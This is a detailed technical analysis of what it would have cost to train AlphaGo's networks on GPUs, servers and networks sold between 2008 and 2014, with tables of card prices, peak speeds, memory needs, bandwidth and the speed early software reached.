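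The cost tables therefore use 2 × 10^21 FLOP (23 petaflop/s-days) for AlphaGo Lee, with a low value of 3 × 10^20 and a high value of 1.3 × 10^22. A team that budgeted for only the low value could not count on reproducing the program that beat Lee Sedol.

The extra computation made AlphaGo Lee stronger. In DeepMind's tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Lee rated 3,739 Elo and AlphaGo Fan 3,144, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. AlphaGo Lee also ran on faster chips, so training does not account for the whole gap.

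### AlphaGo Zero's far larger bill

The multimillion-dollar figures often quoted for AlphaGo's training are for AlphaGo Zero. One such figure comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which puts the price of renting TPUs for the three-day run's self-play games at about $3 million, assuming 211 moves a game. At 0.4 seconds a move on four TPUs, the 4.9 million games take 460,000 TPU-hours, so the estimate implies a rental price of about $6.50 per TPU-hour.

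AlphaGo Zero's computation is much easier to count, because DeepMind published the number of games and the number of simulations per move:

| Run | Games | Evaluations per move | GFLOP per evaluation | Self-play FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 16.2 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 33.2 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI's table lists 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, so the formula, though very uncertain for AlphaGo Lee, works well when the inputs are known. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used about 160 times as much compute as the middle estimate for AlphaGo Lee, and its three-day run about 13 times as much. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the version between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, as the first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It estimates that each used over ten times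 as much compute as any earlier model.

Scaling down the blog post's 2018 rental price by the number of operations would put the cost of AlphaGo Lee's training at around $220,000. Google did not rent out TPUs until February 2018, so no outside team could have rented them when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaGo Zero trained faster than AlphaGo Lee because DeepMind ran far more processors at once, not because AlphaGo Zero needed less computation. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. If AlphaGo Zero played its games at a steady pace, it had used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by then, nearly seven times the middle estimate for AlphaGo Lee and about equal to the high one.

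## Speed and price of processors sold from 2008 to 2014

Most neural-network researchers used NVIDIA GPUs. The price of peak speed on NVIDIA's gaming cards fell almost ninefold, from about $1.05 per GFLOP/s in June 2008 to $0.12 in September 2014. The company's Tesla cards, which it sold to laboratories and data centres, cost several times more for the same speed.

The table lists the main cards of the period. Prices are in dollars of the launch year, and a tilde marks an estimate.

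| Card | Line | Launch | Price | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | GFLOP/s per dollar | Memory (GB) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 | Gaming | June 2008 | $650 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1 | 236 |
| C1060 | Tesla | August 2008 | $1,699 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 4 | 160 |
| GTX 480 | Gaming | March 2010 | $499 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 250 |
| C2050 | Tesla | Spring 2010 | $2,499 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 3 | 238 |
| GTX 580 | Gaming | November 2010 | $499 | 1.58 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 244 |
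| GTX 680 | Gaming | March 2012 | $499 | 3.09 | 6.2 | 2 | 195 |
| K20X | Tesla | November 2012 | ~$4,000 | 3.95 | 1.0 | 6 | 235 |
| GTX Titan | Gaming | February 2013 | $999 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 250 |
| GTX 780 Ti | Gaming | November 2013 | $699 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 3 | 250 |
| K40 | Tesla | November 2013 | ~$5,000 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 12 | 235 |
| Titan Black | Gaming | February 2014 | $999 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6 | 250 |
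| GTX 980 | Gaming | September 2014 | $549 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 4 | 165 |
| K80 | Tesla | November 2014 | ~$5,000 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 24 | 300 |

NVIDIA published no list price for the K20X. The Register's *Nvidia launches not one but two Kepler2 GPU coprocessors* (2012) estimated $3,000 to $3,500 for the smaller K20 and $500 to $1,000 more for the K20X. The middle of the K20X's estimated range is $4,000. The $5,000 price for the K40 and the K80 is a round-number assumption and could be wrong by a third.

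Shops did not always charge the list price. The GTX 580 launched at $499, but Legit Reviews found it on sale that day for $550 to $590 (*NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review*, 2010). Older cards became cheaper quickly. In *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*, Smith (2010) put the eight-month-old GTX 480 at $400 to $420, which made it as good a buy per FLOP as the GTX 580 that replaced it. The slower GTX 460 cost about $190 and gave 4.8 GFLOP/s per dollar, 50% more than the GTX 580, but a team buying slower cards needs more of them and more machines to hold them.

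The table leaves out AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, whose cards often had higher peak speeds for the money. Those peaks were hard to reach in general computing. In a test by the review site AnandTech (2010), NVIDIA's GTX 480 counted solutions to a chess puzzle nearly five times as fast as AMD's Radeon HD 5870, although the AMD card's peak speed was about twice as high. Speed on this puzzle is a poor guide to speed on a neural network, but the established software for general computing on GPUs was NVIDIA's CUDA, which did not run on AMD cards.

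### How to calculate peak speed

Each core on these chips can do one multiply-add per clock cycle, or two FLOP. The GTX 580 has 512 cores running at 1,544 MHz:

$$512 \times 1.544 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 1.58 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The table lists lower speeds for the 2008 cards than NVIDIA's ratings, with the C1060 at 622 GFLOP/s instead of 933. Lal Shimpi and Wilson (2008) explain in *NVIDIA's 1.4 Billion Transistor GPU* that each core of this generation could sometimes do an extra multiplication alongside its multiply-add. NVIDIA's figure counts three FLOP per cycle, while the table counts two because a network's calculations are multiply-adds. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, also lists 622 GFLOP/s for this chip. Using 933 would make 2008 hardware look 50% faster for AlphaGo than it was.

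The table uses each card's guaranteed clock speed, but later cards could run faster when they had power and cooling to spare. The difference is small for the GTX 680, which goes from 1,006 to 1,058 MHz, but large for the K80, which can go from 5.6 to 8.7 TFLOP/s. OpenAI's figure of 8.5 TFLOP/s for the K80 is close to the top of that range.

### Gaming cards and Tesla cards

In 2008, buyers who chose a Tesla C1060 over a GTX 280 mostly paid extra for memory. Both cards had 240 cores, the same peak speed, and 78 GFLOP/s in double precision (64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need). The C1060 had four times the memory and cost 2.6 times as much.

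The gap in price per FLOP widened in 2010. The GTX 480 gave 6.5 times as much single-precision speed per dollar as the C2050, although NVIDIA built both from the same chip design. The gaming card also had more cores enabled, 480 against 448, and a faster clock. The GTX 680 gave about 6 times as much speed per dollar as the K20X, and the GTX 780 Ti gave about 8 times as much as the K40. The GTX 980 gave between 5 and 8 times as much as the K80, depending on the K80's clock speed.

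Manufacturing cost explains little of the price difference. NVIDIA sold similar chips to gamers and to customers who needed double precision, and it limited the gaming version so that the second group would not buy it. The chip in the GTX 480 could run double precision at half its single-precision speed, but NVIDIA capped it at 1/8. The company confirmed the cap to AnandTech, which described it as a market segmentation choice. By 2012, the ratio on the gaming card was down to 1/24, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 680 Review*. The K20X ran double precision at a third of its single-precision speed, which made it about ten times faster than the GTX 680 at double precision.

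Competition probably widened the gap too. AMD had a rival for most of NVIDIA's gaming cards, and Smith's review lists a pair of Radeon HD 6870s at $480 to $500 as an alternative to one GTX 580. NVIDIA compared its Tesla cards with much more expensive clusters of ordinary processors. Its announcement of the C2050 advertised a cluster's performance at a tenth of the cost (NVIDIA, 2009), which could make a $2,499 card look cheap.

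The cap on double precision would not have slowed AlphaGo's training, since networks of the time trained in 32-bit. The loss of error-correcting memory (ECC) matters a little more. ECC stores extra bits so that the card can detect and repair accidental bit flips. NVIDIA's datasheet, *Tesla C2050 / C2070 GPU Computing Processor* (2010), lists the main memory, caches and registers as protected. ECC takes up an eighth of the main memory, which leaves 2.625 GB of the C2050's 3 GB.

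Most flipped bits in a training run would do no lasting harm, because training adjusts the weights from small, noisy samples and later steps would correct a slightly wrong number. A flip that made one weight enormous could ruin the network, so a team with gaming cards would have to save the weights regularly and go back to an earlier copy if the training error suddenly jumped. Over several weeks on dozens of cards, this would be a nuisance, but it would hardly justify paying six times as much.

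Tesla's support was a limited advantage, since the C2050 datasheet refers customers to the reseller for replacements and warranty claims, as with a gaming card. Cooling mattered more in practice. The K20X had no fan and was sold only through server makers, who designed the airflow around it. Gaming cards had their own fans and were designed for the space of a desktop case, and Smith found the GTX 480 hot and loud. Putting four gaming cards in one box took some care. Gaming cards also had less memory, which limited the size of network and mini-batch that each could hold.

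The GTX Titan and the Titan Black fell between the two lines. Each cost $999 and had 6 GB of memory and fast double precision, but no ECC.

### How fast prices fell

The largest relevant study of how quickly GPUs became cheaper is by Epoch AI, which combined two existing data sets to cover 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI divided each card's peak 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

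Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre cards from 2007 to 2025. They found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

| Trend | Doubling time (years) | Improvement over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 | 5.4 times |
| Epoch AI, 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 7.5 times |
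| Epoch AI, best value in each month | 2.95 | 4.1 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, data-centre GPUs | 2.5 | 5.1 times |

A team buying in 2008 would have paid roughly five to eight times as much per FLOP as one buying in 2014. Computation that required $100,000 of cards in 2014 would have required $500,000 to $800,000 of cards in 2008, if the older cards reached the same fraction of their peak speed. This difference is smaller than the tenfold uncertainty in AlphaGo Lee's operation count.

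The faster trend for machine-learning cards is weak evidence that those cards improved more quickly. The trend is based on 26 cards, and the confidence interval for its doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, allows a fourfold to fifteenfold improvement over six years. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories may have moved to better cards over time, and considers a doubling time of 2.5 years more reliable.

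The study of data-centre cards has a similar problem for this period. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed grew 51.4% a year while launch prices rose 14.8%, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. Some of the speed came from special units for matrix arithmetic, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 and extended to 32-bit work in 2020, after AlphaGo. The researchers also dropped about a third of the cards from their price analysis because they could not find reliable launch prices. In the hardware table, Tesla cards improved three- to fivefold from the C1060 to the K80, reaching fivefold only if the K80 holds its highest clock speed.

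The performance per dollar of gaming cards rose 8.8 times from the GTX 280 to the GTX 980, faster than the general trend, partly because the GTX 280 was poor value. In the month it launched, a buyer could get an 8800 GT, an older card with a peak of 336 GFLOP/s, for about $200. Measured from that card, the improvement is fivefold, close to Epoch AI's trend. The GTX 280's price also fell soon after launch. Smith (2010) recalls in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 480 and GTX 470* that competition with AMD cut the prices of cards of that generation by hundreds of dollars almost overnight.

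An older estimate by the research group AI Impacts (2017) is lower than all of these. It found that the best value on the market improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or only 2.4 to 4 times in six years. The group didn't look at the typical card, and Epoch AI's slowest trend is also the one for the best value in each month. If AI Impacts is right, the price of computation in 2008 was closer to the price in 2014, and training AlphaGo would have been affordable earlier.

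Choosing the right line of cards improved speed per dollar about as much as waiting six years. A GTX 580 bought in 2010 gave 3.2 GFLOP/s per dollar, while a K80 bought four years later gave 1.1, or 1.7 at its highest clock speed.

### The rest of the machine

A card needs a host computer with a processor, memory, disks and a power supply. The Register estimated that adding two Tesla K20X cards would roughly triple the price of a server. That implies that the server cost about as much as one K20X, or $4,000, and that the complete machine cost 1.5 times as much as its cards. Cottier and colleagues found a factor of 1.64 for later NVIDIA systems, so their figure seems to work for 2012 as well.

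NVIDIA also sold rack-mounted boxes with four Tesla GPUs. The S1070 cost $7,999 in 2008 (Computer Graphics World, 2008), about $1,200 more than four separate C1060 cards. The S2050 cost $12,995 in 2010, $3,000 more than four C2050s. Neither box included a host computer, so the buyer had to connect it to a server.

The host computer accounts for a much larger share of the total price with gaming cards than with Tesla cards. Two GTX 680s in a $4,000 server would make a $5,000 machine, with 80% of the money spent on the server, which does little of the arithmetic. A sensible buyer would instead put four cards in a large desktop PC. The table uses assumed prices of $2,000 for that PC without its cards and $4,000 for a server that hosts Tesla cards.

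| Year | Machine | Price | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | PC with four GTX 280 | $4,600 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 2010 | PC with four GTX 580 | $4,000 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 2010 | Server with one S2050 | $17,000 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | PC with four GTX 680 | $4,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | Server with two K20X | $12,000 | 7.9 | 0.66 |
| 2014 | PC with four GTX 980 | $4,200 | 18.4 | 4.4 |

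Including the host computer roughly doubles the price of a set of gaming cards, which halves the speed per dollar. This does not change the comparison much. A complete gaming machine still gave five to seven times the speed per dollar of a Tesla machine of the same year, and the speed per dollar of gaming machines rose about eightfold from 2008 to 2014. These prices exclude the network between machines.

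### Electricity

Electricity is a larger share of the total cost for gaming cards than for modern data-centre chips, because the cards are so cheap to buy. Four GTX 580s draw 976 W at their rated power. If the host adds 300 W and cooling adds 50% to the total, the machine and its cooling use 1.9 kW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American businesses paid at the time, the electricity costs about $140 a month.

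By the formula of Cottier and colleagues, the machine loses only about $105 of its $4,000 value in the same month, so electricity would be more than half the amortized cost, compared with 9% in their data on recent AI systems. For the S2050 machine, it would be about 23%. Both shares are probably overestimates, since a card that often waits for data draws less than its rated power. For a team that buys the machines for one project, $140 a month for electricity adds little to the purchase price.

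Newer cards also used much less energy for the same work. At peak speed, one petaflop/s-day takes 9,100 kilowatt-hours on GTX 280s, 3,700 on GTX 580s and 860 on GTX 980s, not counting hosts and cooling. Energy use fell more than tenfold, slightly more than price did. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that speed per watt improved faster than speed per dollar.

### Server processors of 2008 and 2012

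Ordinary server processors cost far more for the same arithmetic. Intel's Xeon E5450, on sale in 2008, had four 3.0 GHz cores, each performing up to 8 single-precision FLOP per cycle. Its peak speed was 96 GFLOP/s and its list price was about $850. The Xeon E5-2670 of 2012 had eight 2.6 GHz cores, each performing up to 16 FLOP per cycle, for a peak of 333 GFLOP/s at about $1,550.

| Year | Server CPU (GFLOP/s per dollar) | Gaming GPU (GFLOP/s per dollar) | Ratio |
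|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.11 (Xeon E5450) | 0.96 (GTX 280) | 8 |
| 2012 | 0.21 (Xeon E5-2670) | 6.2 (GTX 680) | 29 |

The Tesla C2050 had less than four times the speed per dollar of the E5450, well short of the tenfold saving that NVIDIA advertised for whole clusters. Gaming cards did provide a tenfold or greater saving from 2010 onwards. Matching the peak speed of one $499 GTX 680 in 2012 would have taken nine or ten E5-2670s, which would have cost more than $14,000 without servers.

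## Memory and network limits on older machines

A gaming card from 2008 had enough memory to train AlphaGo's networks. The GTX 280 came with 1 GB, and training AlphaGo Fan's policy network takes about 140 MB. Moving weights between machines and reading the training data would have been harder, but equipment on sale in 2008 could handle both.

### Memory on the card

During training, the card's memory holds the weights and the activations, which are the outputs of each layer. The backward pass needs the activations of every layer, so the card holds them all until it finishes the mini-batch.

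The policy network has 3.88 million weights. At 4 bytes each, they take 15.5 MB. Each of the 12 main layers outputs 192 numbers at each of the board's 361 points, so a mini-batch of 16 positions needs:

$$16 \times 12 \times 361 \times 192 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 53 \text{ MB}$$

The backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight and activation, which measures how much the error would change if that number changed. Software can discard most of the activation gradients as it goes, so doubling the memory for weights and activations more than covers the gradients.

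| Network | Positions per mini-batch | Weights (MB) | Activations (MB) | Total, doubled (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, policy | 16 | 16 | 53 | 137 |
| AlphaGo Fan, value | 32 | 16 | 106 | 245 |
| AlphaGo Lee, policy | 16 | 27 | 71 | 196 |
| AlphaGo Lee, value | 32 | 28 | 142 | 339 |

(DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Lee's mini-batch sizes. The last two rows assume that they stayed the same.)

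Even the largest network takes only a third of the memory of a GTX 280, a 2008 card. Real programs use more than this, because the driver needs some memory and many convolution routines make temporary copies of a layer's input. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, gives an idea of how much more. It has 60 million weights (240 MB), and its designers had to split it across two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB each. The same arithmetic gives only about 1.4 GB for AlexNet: 720 MB for the weights, their gradients and a running average of past gradients, and 670 MB for the activations of 128 images and their gradients. If AlexNet did not fit in 3 GB, it used more than twice the calculated memory. Doubling the largest figure for AlphaGo gives about 680 MB, which still fits on the GTX 280.

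### Why Go networks need so little memory

AlphaGo's policy network does almost twice as much arithmetic per input as AlexNet but has about a fifteenth as many weights. OpenAI counts 0.75 billion multiply-adds for one AlexNet image, or about 12 per weight. The policy network does 1.4 billion multiply-adds with 3.88 million weights, or 361 per weight, because it applies every filter at every point of the board. Most of AlexNet's weights are in fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image.

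Small mini-batches also reduced memory use. One Go position produces 3.3 MB of activations, slightly more than one AlexNet image, but DeepMind trained on 16 positions at a time, compared with 128 images for AlexNet.

Before 2015, a GPU lost most of its advantage when a network did not fit in its memory. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues gave this as a reason for building DistBelief, Google's system for training one network on many machines. Their speech-recognition network, which they called moderately sized, had 42 million weights, 11 times as many as AlphaGo's policy network.

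### When memory would run out

By the same count, a mini-batch of about 145 positions would fill the memory of a GTX 280 training the 192-filter policy network. AlphaGo Fan's reinforcement-learning stage used far more positions per update, because it adjusted the weights only once every 128 games. At 250 moves a game, that is 32,000 positions, or 640 for each of DeepMind's 50 GPUs, which would need 4.3 GB per GPU. No gaming card in the price table had that much memory before the GTX Titan of 2013.

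A card with too little memory for a full batch can process it in parts. The correction to the weights is a sum over positions, so the card can process 64 positions, keep the sum, then process the next 64 and add their sum to it. The result and the amount of arithmetic stay the same.

Deeper networks need more memory. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used a network with about 80 convolutional layers of 256 filters. Training it on a mini-batch of 32 positions would take about 2.2 GB, not counting the extra copies kept by its normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's output. The standard GTX 280, GTX 580 and GTX 680 all had less than that, though NVIDIA's partners also sold a GTX 580 with 3 GB and a GTX 680 with 4 GB. Splitting the mini-batch into smaller pieces and adding up the results works less well here, because the normalisation layers use averages over the positions that the card processes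 together. A team trying to train AlphaGo Zero on standard gaming cards in 2010 would therefore have run short of memory, in addition to facing an enormous cost.

### Traffic between machines

DeepMind trained the policy network on 50 GPUs using DistBelief. Dean and colleagues describe a system in which each copy of the network works on its own share of the data, and machines called parameter servers hold the master copy of the weights. Before each mini-batch, a GPU's program fetches the latest weights. Afterwards it sends back a gradient for every weight, so the two transfers are the same size.

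The supervised stage took 340 million steps in three weeks, or 3.75 steps a second for each GPU. If every step moved a full copy each way, the traffic per GPU was:

$$3.75 \times 15.5 \text{ MB} \approx 58 \text{ MB/s each way}$$

A gigabit Ethernet link carries at most 125 MB/s each way, so two GPUs nearly fill it. A PC with four GPUs would need about 233 MB/s. Together, the parameter servers would have to send and receive 2.9 GB/s, which takes around 25 gigabit links. Value-network training needs less bandwidth, 26 MB/s per GPU, because its mini-batches are twice as large.

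Slower cards each need less bandwidth because they finish fewer steps a second, but the total stays the same. The supervised stage moves about 5.3 petabytes each way on any cards, so finishing in three weeks takes 2.9 GB/s. Widening the network to AlphaGo Lee's 256 filters barely changes the bandwidth that a card of a given speed needs, because the weights and the arithmetic both grow 1.75 times.

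Slow links between machines were a much bigger problem for neural networks with more weights than AlphaGo's. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) considers a network with 250 million weights, or 1 GB. GPUs could compute its gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending a copy over ordinary gigabit Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds. If each GPU has its own link, AlphaGo's 15.5 MB takes an eighth of a second to send over the same Ethernet, which is less than the 0.27 seconds or so that DeepMind's GPUs took to compute on a mini-batch.

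Self-play games don't require GPUs to communicate with each other. Each GPU loads the weights once and can then play for days, sending back one position per game. Self-play accounts for 84% of the middle estimate for AlphaGo Lee, so most of the work could run on machines with an ordinary network.

### Exchanging less often

The cheapest remedy is to exchange weights less often. DistBelief lets each copy of the network fetch weights and send gradients only every few steps. With one exchange every four steps, each GPU needs about 15 MB/s, so one gigabit link is enough for a PC with four GPUs. Alternatively, the PC can add up the gradients from its four GPUs and send only the total, which cuts traffic by the same factor.

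Either way, the copies drift further apart between exchanges, so each GPU works from older weights. Dean and colleagues admit there is little theoretical assurance that this is safe for deep networks, but they found that it worked remarkably well in practice. Their reported experiments exchanged at every step, though, so they are not direct evidence about exchanging every fourth step. Dean and colleagues made training more stable by starting with a single copy and adding the rest later, and by giving each weight its own step size.

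The age of the weights also limits how many slow cards a team can use. Silver and colleagues discarded updates computed from weights more than 100 steps old. With 200 GPUs, about 199 other updates would arrive while one GPU computed its own, so most of the work would be discarded. A team that needed 200 older cards to match DeepMind's 50 could not use them all without changing this setup.

Grouping the cards solves this. Four cards in one PC can each take four positions from the same mini-batch of 16 and add their gradients, so the PC counts as one worker and 200 cards act as 50 workers. The cards exchange gradients over the PC's internal bus, which is much faster than a gigabit network. Splitting the mini-batch should slow training only slightly, because DeepMind's GPUs were hardly more efficient when they evaluated eight positions together than one at a time. Grouping doesn't reduce the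 traffic between PCs, however, and a PC that finishes a mini-batch as fast as one of DeepMind's GPUs still needs 58 MB/s.

According to Coates and colleagues, a server can practically hold four GPUs, or perhaps eight, before it runs short of power, cooling, processor time or capacity to move data. At four per server, a team with 200 GPUs would have needed about 50 servers.

### The price of a faster network

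Faster networks were on sale in 2008, and the cheaper kind was InfiniBand, which was built for scientific clusters. In insideHPC's *User Response* (2009), a collection of reader comments, one supplier priced a 24-port InfiniBand switch at about $4,000, or $167 a port. An adapter cost about $500 and a cable about $60. The connection carried 16 gigabits (2 GB) of actual data a second, more than eight times what four GPUs need.

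Fifty GPUs need 13 PCs at four cards each. Connecting them would have cost about $11,300, including the full price of the switch. The PCs cost about $60,000 with GTX 280s, so the network adds 19%, close to the 23% that Cottier and colleagues found for later systems. The same PCs could act as the parameter servers, and each would then send and receive about 430 MB/s, a fifth of its link's capacity.

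InfiniBand's price does not reflect the risk of installing its software. The same supplier warned that until very recently, installation had been unreliable on all but a few versions of Linux.

Ten-gigabit Ethernet worked with ordinary software but cost more. The insideHPC readers gave switch prices of $583 to $750 a port for May 2008, with adapters at around $500. Large switches, which a cluster of 13 PCs did not need, cost far more per port. In *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008) assumed $7,000 for a 48-port gigabit switch, or $146 a port, and $700,000 for a 128-port 10-gigabit switch, or about $5,500 a port.

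Borrowing machines in an existing data centre could have been worse than buying a small cluster. According to Al-Fares and colleagues, data centres usually saved money by giving the links between switches less capacity than the machines below them could use. In a typical design, a machine with a gigabit link could count on only 125 to 400 megabits a second (16 to 50 MB/s) when every machine was busy. That is less than one of DeepMind's GPUs needed if it exchanged weights at every step. Putting all the training machines on the same switch would have avoided the bottleneck.

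Prices fell quickly after that. Network Computing's *10GigE Tipping Point Reached* put the cost of giving a server two 10-gigabit connections at $1,850, when a switch port cost $500. Network Computing's *Emulex and Mellanox Drive Down 10 Gig Cost*, from about 2012, reports that the price of a port had fallen from over $500 to under $300 in two years, and that the manufacturer Mellanox had then announced a 64-port switch for $12,000, or $188 a port. By then, two connections cost less than $1,000 per server.

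By 2013 a university group had a cluster with more network capacity than AlphaGo's training would need. Coates and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, linked 16 servers, each with four 4 GB GTX 680s, by InfiniBand at 56 gigabits a second, which is 30 times the traffic of four GPUs training AlphaGo. The Register (2013) repeated a figure of about $20,000 for this system, compared with about $1 million for the 1,000 machines Google had used for similar work. But 64 GTX 680s at $499 each would cost $32,000 without the servers. The $20,000 probably refers to a three-server version, which Coates and colleagues found sufficient for networks with a billion weights. Its 12 cards would cost about $6,000, leaving a plausible $14,000 for the servers and the network.

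### Storing the training positions

The supervised stage trained on 28.4 million positions, and DeepMind computed the 48 input planes for each one in advance. Every plane contains only zeros and ones, so a position needs one bit per point per plane:

$$28.4 \text{ million} \times 48 \times 361 \text{ bits} \approx 62 \text{ GB}$$

Storing the human game positions in all eight rotations and reflections takes about 490 GB. The value network's 30 million positions take another 66 GB, or 530 GB with the symmetries. Writing each zero or one as a 32-bit number instead of a single bit would take 32 times the space, almost 16 TB for the human games alone.

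A server bought in 2008 typically had between 8 and 32 GB of memory, too little for even the 62 GB version. A 1 TB disk, already on sale for a few hundred dollars, was large enough but too slow. Training picks positions at random, and a disk has to move its head to reach each one. It can do about 100 random reads a second, while four of DeepMind's GPUs would need 240 positions a second.

All 50 GPUs together read only 3,000 positions a second, or 6.5 MB/s, and one disk of the time could read many times faster than that if the data were stored in order. So a team could shuffle the positions once, write them out in the new order and read the file from start to finish. To vary the order across the 24 passes, the program could load a few hundred thousand positions into memory at a time and draw from them at random.

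If the data is divided among the machines, none of them has to read positions from disk during training. Each of 13 PCs would hold 4.7 GB of positions in memory, which was affordable in a desktop PC in 2008. DistBelief already divides data this way, training each copy of the network on its own part. The eight symmetries need no storage, because a processor can rotate or reflect each position just before the GPU processes it. At 60 positions a second per GPU, this takes little computation.

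Ordinary processors prepared the planes. Some planes record whether a move wins or escapes a ladder, a forced chase across the board, so the program has to play the chase out. If that took 10 milliseconds a position, which is only a guess, a four-core PC would need about 20 hours to process the human games.

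## Deep-learning software before 2015 and the speed it reached

A team training AlphaGo's networks on gaming cards could probably have reached about 15% of the cards' peak speed in 2008 and about 30% in 2014. Better software accounts for much of the difference. In 2008 no public program could train such a network on a GPU, so the team would have had to write its own. By late 2014 it could have downloaded most of what it needed.

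### CUDA and the first networks on graphics cards

Until 2007, programmers could use a GPU for general computing only by expressing the calculation as graphics operations. That year NVIDIA released CUDA, a C-like language for its cards. CUDA made it fairly easy to write a working program, but writing a fast one still took detailed knowledge of the chip. The GTX 280, for example, has 240 cores in 30 groups of eight, and each group shares 16 KB of fast memory. All other data sits in the card's slower main memory, which delivers its full speed only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses.

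Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines on a GTX 280. These are single layers that learn to reconstruct their input. Each example takes three passes through the weights and two calculations of how to change them, or about ten FLOP per weight. The largest network had 45 million weights, and the card processed a million examples in 1,726 seconds:

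$$\frac{10 \times 45.1 \times 10^6 \times 10^6}{1{,}726 \text{ s}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

That is 260 GFLOP/s, or 42% of the card's peak.

Raina and colleagues reported that the GPU was 73 times as fast as a dual-core CPU on this network, but only 16 times as fast on one with 4 million weights. The GPU ran at nearly the same speed on both, while the CPU dropped from 14 GFLOP/s on the smaller network to under 4 on the larger one, probably because the larger network overflowed its cache. Speedups from this period therefore depend heavily on the CPU program in the comparison, and the achieved speed is a better guide to what AlphaGo would have cost.

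Two other studies reached much lower speeds on similar cards. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached only 28 GFLOP/s on a GTX 275 with their largest network. Their library returned control to the CPU after every operation and trained on one image at a time, so the card did little work between interruptions. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, also trained on one image at a time. They updated up to 5 billion weights a second on a GTX 280, or about 30 GFLOP/s. They reported a speedup of 40 over their CPU program, but that program must have run at under 1 GFLOP/s, about 1% of what its quad-core processor could reach.

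Convolutional networks with more arithmetic per image reached more GFLOP/s. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, trained one on 512 × 512 images in 34.1 milliseconds per image. That would be 180 GFLOP/s if every filter read all of the previous layer's outputs, but some layers were only partially connected, so the real figure is lower. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), a network for recognising toys took 1,141 seconds for one pass through its data, including testing. At the data set's standard image size of 96 × 96, that is about 215 GFLOP/s.

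| Study | Card | Reported speedup | Compared with | Achieved speed (GFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, largest network | GTX 280 | 73 | Dual-core CPU, tuned library | 260 | 42% |
| Raina and colleagues, many small matrices | GTX 280 | 10 | Dual-core CPU, tuned library | 84 | 13% |
| Scherer and Behnke | GTX 285 | 95 to 115 | CPU, one thread | up to 180 | up to 25% |
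| Strigl and colleagues | GTX 275 | 8 | CPU, Intel's libraries | 28 | 4% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | 40 | CPU | 30 | 5% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | GTX 480 or 580 | 60 | CPU, compiler-optimized | 215 | 14% to 16% |

(The shares use a peak of two FLOP per core per cycle, as in the price table. Strigl and colleagues also reported a speedup of 24, against plain CPU code.)

AlphaGo's policy network is most like the 2011 network, but it takes 1.4 billion multiply-adds per position, compared with about 1.0 billion per image for the 2011 network. The 2011 program was not especially well tuned. Cireşan and colleagues called manual optimization of CUDA code "very time-consuming and error prone" and relied on the new cache in the GTX 480 and 580 instead.

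Because of that cache, new cards outperformed old ones by more than the difference in their peak speeds. The program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, which had about half the peak speed. A team using the same code on 2008 hardware might therefore have reached only 9% to 15% of peak speed.

### Theano, Torch and AlexNet

From 2010, researchers could use frameworks instead of writing CUDA themselves. Theano (2010) took a formula written in Python, worked out its derivatives and generated code for the GPU. Torch7 (2011) supplied ready-made layers that researchers could combine into a network with a short script.

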